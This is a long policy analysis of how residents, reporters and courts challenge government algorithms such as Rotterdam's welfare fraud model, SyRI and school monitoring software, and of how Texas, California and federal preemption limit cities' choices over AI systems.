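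Studies of child-welfare agencies suggest that the effect of a score depends on the case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

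An override usually helps only one family. The county could change the setting if managers looked for patterns in the overrides. They could ask, for example, whether 18 is the right threshold for mandatory investigations when supervisors cancel a fifth of them. Families cannot easily start that review because they do not see the override records.

### Requests for records

A records request can reveal settings that an individual appeal does not. But the requester has to know that the system exists, ask for the right documents and often wait months or sue. The Knight Institute, which litigates over free speech, sued a Texas school district for records about its digital monitoring of students. The case was still in court when the institute filed its *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

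Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities about their fraud-prediction models. Only Rotterdam handed over enough information for a full test, and it released the most sensitive part by accident. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that most municipalities disclose less than Rotterdam did.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam hired the consulting firm Accenture to develop a model that would find people who were receiving welfare improperly. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) dates the decision to 2017. The model scored the city's roughly 30,000 recipients from 0 to 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some only had to provide documents, but others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.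 Hundreds of people lost their benefits.

The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, marital status, neighborhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, such as comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Unlike in Amsterdam's Smart Check, nobody could easily see how much each variable added to a score.

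The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a welfare rule, intentionally or not, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of that size would have included about 880. Yet the model relied on age more than on any other variable, and younger people got higher scores.

The Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's auditor, warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination. The city's code contained a test for whether certain groups were overrepresented among people with high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used this test.

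Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED connect the decision to the auditors' findings. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after it changed the variables four times. Both the auditors' findings and the city's tests could have contributed. Van Schie and colleagues write in their abstract that the city ended the model in 2023 after Lighthouse's investigation, but their table gives 2021, which matches the city's account.

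### What outside testers found

The reporters first obtained the model's training code, a list of variables and the city's performance tests. In autumn 2022, after nearly two years of requests and negotiations, Rotterdam agreed to release the finished model. For privacy reasons, it refused to share the training data and sent charts summarizing it instead. But the file behind the charts contained the data itself, without names, phone numbers or postal codes. The reporters kept the data under strict access rules for their analysis and planned to delete it after publication.

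With the model and the data, they could change one fact at a time. For example, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. They counted the highest-scoring tenth of people in the training data as high risk and found that:

- women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be high risk
- people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch
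- migrant mothers with several other disadvantages were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men with the opposite characteristics

The model also did not predict violations very well. According to the city's evaluation, it was 50 percent better than choosing people at random. If random checks find violations in 210 of 1,000 cases, a model that is 50 percent better would find 315. That would spare 105 people a needless investigation, but 685 others would still face one. A city would have to decide whether that improvement justified using gender and language to choose whom to investigate.

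The tests could not show whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants, because the reporters did not know which people in the data had broken a rule. The scores also came from one version of a model that the city retrained every year. Some of the hypothetical people may have had combinations of characteristics that are rare in real life.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said no version of the model could be completely free of bias. It also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. But the city would not share details of the replacement it was developing, so outsiders could not check it for the same problems.

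Access determines what outsiders can test. Reporters tested New York's MyCity chatbot by typing in questions, but those who examined Smart Check had to send their tests to Amsterdam's staff. A welfare recipient could also have tried the chatbot at home, but could not have run either welfare model.

### The Houston teachers' case

A court can sometimes stop a city from relying on a system without deciding whether its scores are correct. The Houston school district rated teachers partly by comparing their students' test results with a statistical prediction. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a formula it treated as a trade secret. The district used low ratings as grounds for ending teachers' contracts, and the teachers' union and several teachers sued.

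The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property without fair procedures, and a public employee's right to keep a job can count as property. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take a claim under this rule to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. A teacher could have lost a job because of a typing error or a fault in the code and been unable to find the mistake.

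The judge rejected the teachers' other main claims. A government may use a crude measure if it has a rational connection to a legitimate goal, and the ratings met that low standard. The judge also did not require SAS to publish its formula, but the district might not be able to dismiss teachers based on a secret formula. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to use such ratings to end teachers' contracts as long as teachers could not verify them.

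This ruling came before trial, and other courts do not have to follow it. It also depended on the teachers' legal interest in their jobs. A tenant who waits longer for a repair might not be able to show that the city took away anything the Constitution protects.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch national system that combined data from different government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities and other agencies could ask the national government to run it. Van Schie and colleagues describe its use in particular neighborhoods, often ones where many residents had a migration background. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the Dutch state over SyRI.

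In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither residents nor the court could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The law had too few safeguards to justify the intrusion, so the court declared the relevant provisions invalid.

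The judgment affected everyone SyRI could have scored, which an individual appeal could not have done. However, it did not ban risk scoring or cover the models that cities ran under other laws. Rotterdam used its own model for more than a year afterwards.

Both courts treated secrecy as a legal problem in itself. This helps people who cannot get the data needed to prove that a score is wrong or discriminatory. But a city could respond by disclosing more while keeping the same system, so a successful challenge may not change whom the system selects.

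### A Kansas school district's monitoring software

The public schools in Lawrence, Kansas, used an AI tool called Gaggle to search everything students had in the district's Google accounts. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that Gaggle flagged material it classified as a safety risk. The district signed a $162,000 contract for the tool in 2023, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*.

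Students noticed Gaggle because it flagged and seized work by art and journalism students, according to the complaint described in LHS Budget's *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025). A lawyer demanded in May 2024 that the district stop using it. The district refused, and the school board renewed the contract that July.

In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the district in federal court, arguing that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025). The district then asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not mention it had switched to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring. A lawsuit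 against one product can leave the monitoring policy in place if the district is free to buy another.

The students amended their complaint and requested records about the switch. The district acknowledged the requests but did not produce the records. The judge ruled that the district had violated the state's open records law and ordered it to comply, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. In June 2026 she found that the district had not acted in good faith.

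The district had to pay the students about $113,000 for legal fees and costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. That is about 70 percent of the Gaggle contract's price, so the ruling gives other districts a financial reason to answer records requests. But the ruling settled only the dispute over records, not whether an AI system may search students' files or what it may flag.

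### Lawsuits that leave the setting in place

On October 2, 2026, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San José's license-plate cameras (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). Two civil rights groups had argued that the police should need a warrant to search data from the city's 500-plus cameras. The judge followed an earlier ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets.

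The law is not settled, and San José faces another case in federal court. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026), written by lawyers for the losing side, contrasts the decision with a federal ruling that automated license plate readers are mass surveillance. San Diego's council did not need to find a constitutional violation to end its own program.

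A lawsuit can also concern a family's treatment without directly challenging the model. Two parents with intellectual disabilities are suing Allegheny County over the removal of their baby. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes claims of false testimony, withheld services and disability discrimination, but does not mention the screening tool. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case.

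According to the family's lawyers, a caseworker told the parents that "the machine" had labeled them high risk. This is hard to reconcile with what Rittenhouse and colleagues report, that caseworkers outside the screening office do not see the score. If the case goes to trial, evidence could show who saw it. But a judgment for the parents on the other claims would not require the county to change the tool.

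Federal civil rights officials can look for patterns across more cases than one family's lawyers can. The Associated Press (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, after several people filed complaints. Federal officials may be able to obtain records that a family cannot, but the family does not control whether the inquiry continues.

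### How people learn that they can object

Most of these challenges relied on information that an affected person could not have obtained alone. Auditors and reporters revealed how Rotterdam's model worked. The Houston teachers knew their ratings but needed a union and a lawsuit to show that nobody outside SAS could verify them. Even the court in the SyRI case did not get to see the risk model.

Visible systems are easier to contest. The Lawrence students could see that their files had disappeared, and anyone in San José can see a camera. But a tenant who waits six weeks for a repair cannot tell whether the crew is short of staff or the repairs tool keeps ranking her request last. If the city published the ranking and the name of the official responsible for it, she would at least know what to ask and whom to ask.

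The city could also learn from successful complaints. For example, staff might move 30 requests up the list after tenants complain. If these were all cheap repairs that a clerk entered with the wrong price, staff could correct the prices. If they were all expensive heating repairs, the city would have a reason to change the ranking itself.

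## When state or national law decides instead

A city can change a setting only if the law above it leaves the choice open. State and national governments limit that choice in four main ways.

| What the higher government does | Example with the repairs tool | What the city can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bars local rules | A state law voids city ordinances on how landlords use AI to rank repairs | Perhaps the ranking for its own flats |
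| Sets a minimum | A state law requires cities to tell tenants that software ranks their requests | Whether to tell them more, such as how it ranks them |
| Governs the service itself | A state law gives landlords 24 hours to restore heat | The order of all other repairs |
| Attaches conditions to money or purchasing | A state housing grant requires a certain risk score | Whether to take the grant |

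*Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. The broadest form is a bar on local rules, which overrides even ordinances compatible with state law. A minimum standard overrides only weaker local rules. California's limits on sharing license-plate data are a minimum standard, so San Diego could adopt a stricter rule.

Laws about the service itself can have the most influence on what an AI system does, even if they never mention AI. If the law sets a 24-hour deadline for restoring heat, a broken boiler has to be dealt with first, whatever ranking the vendor built in. Residents who want a system to behave differently may therefore need to change a housing or welfare law rather than an AI law.

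### The city as regulator and as buyer

A state law that bars cities from regulating AI may still leave a city free to demand an adjustable ranking in its own repairs tool. When a city buys a tool, it is deciding what it will pay for, as any customer does, rather than telling other people what they may do. An ordinance against ranking repairs by cost would bind every landlord in the city, but a contract term binds only a vendor that has agreed to it.

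The US Supreme Court has made a similar distinction in labor law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), it ruled against Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The refusal punished companies for how they treated their workers, and federal law did not allow states to add their own punishment. But in the Boston Harbor case (1993), the court let a public authority require contractors on a cleanup project to accept a labor agreement, as a private owner might have done to avoid delays.

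Neither case involved AI, but by analogy, a city takes less legal risk when a term concerns the product it is buying. For example, it could insist on a repairs tool that never ranks by cost. Refusing to deal with any vendor that sells private landlords tools that do rank by cost would be riskier.

Both cases were also about federal law. A state legislature has more power over its own cities. It can usually rewrite their purchasing rules or forbid a particular contract term, so a city keeps its buying power only if the legislature has not taken that away too. Buying power also protects fewer people, because a contract for the city's own flats does not cover a private landlord's tenants.

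### Texas bars local rules and writes its own

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 149, "supersedes and preempts any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a city or county adopts on the use of AI systems. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the aim is to prevent a patchwork of local rules.

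The clause has no exception for a city's rules about its own systems. Read literally, it would void a face recognition ban like Somerville's or a pause on new AI software like the one proposed in Portland. It does not mention contracts, so a Texas city can probably still negotiate terms such as a fixed threshold. But councils often approve contracts by resolution, and a vendor that disliked a term might argue that the clause voids the resolution.

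That argument looks weak. The words "or other regulation" suggest that the clause covers resolutions that regulate, not ones that approve a purchase. The same legislature also passed SB 1964, which requires local governments to adopt standards for their own AI. It would make little sense to require local standards and also void every local rule on the subject. But this is an inference from the wording, and a cautious city lawyer might still advise the council to put its demands in the contract rather than in an ordinance.

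Texas also sets rules that apply to cities. The table combines the main ones from both laws.

| Subject | What the state requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | The city must tell people that they are interacting with AI, even if this is obvious | Which questions the chatbot refuses |
| Identifying people | No biometric identification without consent if gathering the data would violate a person's rights | Identification that violates no existing right |
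| Discrimination | No AI system intended to discriminate unlawfully | Which measure of fairness to use |
| Decisions about services | A review, minimum standards and a public notice | The threshold |

The rule on identifying people is much weaker than Somerville's ban. Its definition of biometric data excludes photographs, videos and data generated from them, and the rule depends on a right the person already has. A Texas police department can choose not to buy face recognition, but its city council may not be able to ban the purchase by ordinance.

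The discrimination rule in HB 149 depends on intent, and a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. Rotterdam's model rated women as high risk more often than men. In Texas, that gap alone would not prove a violation of this law, although other civil rights laws might apply. The state has made it harder for an elected council to choose a measure of fairness by ordinance, without choosing one itself. Unless the council can put its choice in a contract, city staff or the vendor will probably decide instead.

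Residents cannot sue under HB 149. They can complain online to the state attorney general, who must give a violator 60 days to fix the problem before going to court. Each violation that a court considers impossible to fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's training data, its performance measures and its known limitations. Vendors have refused to give cities this kind of information, so a state investigation could reveal more than a city learned by asking. But a city can start an investigation only by complaining, and it may have to sign a contract before it sees the result.

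### What Texas requires of cities that use AI

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in effect since September 1, 2025, sets rules for how state and local bodies use AI. Its sponsor argued that existing laws did not do enough for transparency, accountability and individual rights when governments use AI, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The law requires cities to adopt a code of ethics and minimum standards written by the state's Department of Information Resources. The department's board adopted both in February 2026, GovTech reports.

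The strictest duties apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are specifically intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, a decision that significantly affects someone's access to a government service. A factor is controlling if it can change the outcome. This test is broad, so a model that can turn an approval into a refusal would meet it even if an employee signs the decision letter.

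But the law excludes systems that only do a "preparatory task" for an assessment. This exclusion might cover tools like New York's voucher ranking and Amsterdam's Smart Check, although they can determine who gets assessed. A Texas city could still choose to treat such a tool as a heightened scrutiny system.

SB 1964 handles updates better than many contracts do. The minimum standards must require a city to document a system's security risks, performance and transparency before launch, and again whenever there is a material change to the system, its data or its intended use. A vendor's retraining could therefore trigger a new review even if it was planned from the start, whereas a planned change might not trigger one under the EU's model clauses. Whether retraining does so depends largely on what counts as "material", which the law does not define.

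Residents get a standardized notice on applications and websites, with general information about the system and its data sources. A tenant would learn from it that software ranks repairs and uses her request history, but the notice would not have to disclose that the cheapest repairs come first.

State agencies must also write impact assessments for heightened scrutiny systems, but the law makes these confidential. Neither rule applies to cities, so a city that wants residents to see why it chose a threshold can publish more than a state agency can.

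### California's narrower clause

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, also preempts local law, but only on how developers of the most powerful models manage catastrophic risk. It displaces city and county rules on this subject adopted since January 1, 2025. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

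SB 53's main duties fall on roughly five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Los Angeles could not impose its own requirement that one of them write a catastrophe plan, but SB 53 does not stop the city from passing an ordinance on welfare scoring, chatbots or license-plate cameras. Both states' preemption clauses are one sentence long, but Texas's is broader because it preempts local rules on the "use" of AI in general, which includes nearly everything a city does with AI.

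SB 53 can also help cities that buy AI systems. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer has to publish the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A city whose vendor plans to switch models could check whether the new model supports Vietnamese. The city would still have to test how accurate the Vietnamese answers are, since the developer does not have to publish that.

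Federal law takes precedence over the act. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A single federal contract could therefore override part of a state law that has displaced a city's rule.

### The federal order against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which uses lawsuits and funding to discourage states from regulating AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three reasons: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; some state laws require companies to embed "ideological bias" in their models; and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

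The order's example of bias is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it claims might force models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. Amsterdam's experience suggests that correcting bias is harder to distinguish from making results less accurate than the order implies. When the city reweighted its training data, it may have corrected its caseworkers' bias or given up some accuracy for fairness. Nobody can apply a rule against altering "truthful outputs" to such a model without first finding out which happened.

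An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one tells federal agencies to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to make those states ineligible for part of their federal broadband money as far as the law allows.
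- Other agencies were to consider giving certain grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or agree not to enforce it.

The order does not mention cities, but a city could lose money for a local broadband project because of a state AI law its council never voted on. Texas had prepared for this kind of conflict. When the governor signed HB 149 in June 2025, he told agencies, in a statement filed with the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), to take whatever action was necessary to protect federal funding if federal law ended up prohibiting the state from enforcing AI rules.

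The order called for a proposal to Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, but not otherwise lawful ones on "State government procurement and use of AI". The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. According to a summary by Carahsoft (2026), a company that sells technology to governments, the framework would preserve states' control over their own AI purchases and services.

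This exemption has two gaps. It limits only what the White House proposes to Congress, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a state purchasing law or an agency from attaching conditions to a grant. It also refers only to state government, not to cities, though a court might well extend it to city purchases because cities get their powers from the state.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

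In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, opponents including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Congress instead to set a strong federal minimum and let states add to it. They warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. At that time, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

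By December 4, three major proposals addressed the most advanced models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None would preempt stronger state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. None has become law, and a later version could still add preemption.

These bills concern whether a developer may release a dangerous model, so they would have little direct effect on most of the settings in a city's systems, such as whether a housing department ranks repairs by cost. A broad preemption clause could matter more. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the June draft as covering state laws related to AI *development*. Such a clause might have covered a state law that made every developer disclose its training data,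 but probably not one that made cities test their tools before use. A city could also have kept asking vendors for an AI FactSheet, because it asks as a customer.

### Federal rules against biased chatbots

The federal government also sets values as a buyer. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not slant its answers toward an ideology, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

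GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* links the December order on state laws to the same aim of keeping ideological bias out of AI. The principles bind federal agencies and, through contracts, their vendors. They do not apply directly to cities but could affect them in three ways, which are inferences rather than reported cases.

A city that joins a contract written for federal agencies might accept the principles in it along with the other terms. This is probably uncommon for now, because most of the state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari studied went through a program run by the states.

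A federal agency might try to require the principles in any chatbot that a city buys with federal grant money. The December order does not do this. Its grant conditions concern the laws that states pass.

*Product defaults.* A developer may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers than to train a special version for the federal government. The federal principles could then shape a city's chatbot, in Vienna as well as in Houston, without appearing in the city's contract. But the developer could also meet the federal terms with a separate system prompt for federal agencies, which would leave other customers' chatbots unchanged.

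The third route is the most plausible because no one at the city has to agree to anything. It is also the hardest to detect. Asking the chatbot about contested topics before and after an update would reveal a change but not its cause, since developers adjust their models for many reasons.

Such a change could help or harm residents. A more truthful model might have told New York's tenants that landlords are not allowed to refuse housing vouchers. Neutrality is harder to define than truthfulness. Some people would call Vienna's gender-neutral rewriting function ideological, but employees choose it by name, so it would probably meet the condition that users can see the judgment. A hidden instruction to rewrite text in the same way would probably not meet that condition.

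### Amsterdam and the duty to punish

Amsterdam built its own welfare model, Smart Check, and controlled every setting in it, but not the welfare system itself. After the Pulitzer Center published an article on Smart Check, a city spokesperson said Amsterdam's policy had long emphasized trust and not punishing people for mistakes. The spokesperson said the city had nevertheless reached "the limits of the local policy space", because national law "obliges municipalities to punish".

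This limited what the city's fairness tests could achieve. Suppose the model flags 100 applications, of which 40 have no problem, 45 contain an honest mistake and 15 contain deliberate fraud. A better model could spare the 40 applicants a needless investigation, but the 45 would still count as correct flags because the model was looking for significant errors of any kind. Amsterdam's chosen measure of fairness covered only wrongful flags, so it left out the harm of punishing someone for a misunderstanding. Adjusting the model's threshold could remove that harm only by finding fewer of the mistakes.

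The spokesperson's explanation is only partly convincing. National law limited what Amsterdam could do after it found a mistake, but the city itself chose to use AI to search for mistakes, and it still had a lot of freedom in deciding whom to investigate. Until 2007, its welfare department's policy was to visit every applicant at home, and it later became more selective.

Gladsaxe, a municipality in Denmark, sought an exemption from national rules so that it could build a model to identify children at risk. A national government could grant such an exemption for a fixed period, require the municipality to publish its results, and then decide whether to change the rule. This would be a more careful way to experiment than repealing the rule for every municipality at once. But families in the exempt municipality would have less protection than families elsewhere, and few of them would have chosen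 to take part.

National law can also give a city a tool that a court later takes away, as happened with SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system.

### The case for letting cities differ

Local officials know things that a legislature cannot put into one rule. A city with cold winters and old boilers has good reason to repair heating first, while a desert city might put air conditioning first. If the state fixes one order of repairs for both, tenants in one of them will wait longer for the repair they need most.

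This argument depends on someone at the city using this knowledge, but local governments in Japan, for example, reported no customization for most of their generative AI tools. When a city keeps the vendor's defaults, freedom from state rules mostly benefits the vendor. This is also the main weakness of barring local rules and putting little in their place, because the council can't choose and no other public body has to.

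Another argument for letting cities decide is that fewer people live under rules they oppose. Suppose two cities each have 100,000 adults. In one, 70 percent want license-plate cameras, and in the other 30 percent do. If the state sets one rule for both, 100,000 people live under a rule they oppose, whether it allows cameras or forbids them. If each city decides for itself, only 60,000 do.

The calculation holds only if every preference deserves equal weight and each city's choice affects only its own residents. Neither condition is always met. Drivers who live in the second city and work in the first will still pass its cameras, but they cannot vote there. For some questions, such as whether a welfare model may use a person's ethnicity, a local majority in favor would not make the choice acceptable.

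Cities can also learn from one another's experiments. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser in Amsterdam, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center article that the city had learned from earlier scandals. Amsterdam left out features that had caused problems elsewhere, such as gender. It would have had fewer mistakes to learn from under a single national system.

However, an experiment helps other cities only if they can see the results. Rotterdam released its training data by accident, and Amsterdam's register entry leaves out how its pilot ended. The people in these experiments also had no choice about taking part. A national government could let cities try different settings on condition that they publish the results, including failures.

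### The case for the same rules everywhere

The strongest reason for uniform rules is that people in the same situation should have the same rights. Dutch welfare law is national, but Rotterdam's model counted poor Dutch language skills against people, while Amsterdam's did not. Amsterdam and Leiden had also used an older tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which treated gender, parenthood, education and neighborhood as risk factors. A mother could therefore be more likely to be investigated because of where she lived, even though she was applying for the same benefit under the same law.

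Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that reviews such systems, thinks governments should profile welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without using protected characteristics such as gender. A national rule like this would have prohibited several local models. But a national government's mistakes can affect the whole country. Amsterdam stopped its pilot within months, whereas the national childcare benefits scandal harmed families for six years.

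Uniform rules can also protect people whom a local majority dislikes. James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that a majority can more easily oppress others in a small society, because a large one contains more competing groups. If a town's voters wanted an AI tool used to investigate only newcomers, the newcomers might have no allies on the council but could find help in the state legislature or the courts.

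But a group that is a small minority in the state may be a majority in one city and use the council to protect itself. Immigrants might persuade a city council to ban face recognition, for example, and the state could then void the ordinance. Madison's argument is therefore a better reason for a state law that guarantees certain protections than for one that stops cities from adding their own.

The last argument is about cost, and it is strongest for small towns. If 200 towns buy the same screening tool and each has to arrange its own $10,000 bias test, they spend $2 million in total, much of it on duplicate work. One thorough test for the whole state might cost $50,000, or $250 per town. Vendors also save money if they can write one set of documents, and a start-up may be unable to afford to write 200.

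But a state can reduce these costs without forbidding local rules. Texas has a standard form for public notices, and any state could pay for a shared test and let towns use the results. Vendors already adjust prices, data connections and languages for each customer, so an adjustable threshold should not be a great burden if they design it into the product, but supporting two hundred different definitions of bias would be. A state could set the definitions and the test method, and let each town choose its own threshold.

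### What a minimum can and cannot settle

A legal minimum with room for stricter local rules seems to offer the benefits of both approaches. It works well when everyone can tell which rule is stricter. For example, a rule is stricter if it requires a city to tell residents more about a system, or if it lets the city share camera records with five agencies rather than 6,000.

Many value choices in AI systems are trade-offs in which neither option is stricter. A higher threshold for welfare investigations protects honest applicants but misses more errors, and putting ill tenants first makes healthy ones wait longer. If a state law allows cities to be "more protective", a court would first have to decide who needs protecting.

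For such choices, a state could limit the worst outcomes and require cities to explain how they decide everything else. It might require every city to restore heat within 24 hours, publish the order in which its software ranks other repairs, and name the official who can change that order. One city could then put the oldest requests first while another prioritized the most vulnerable tenants, and tenants in both would know whom to ask to change the ranking.
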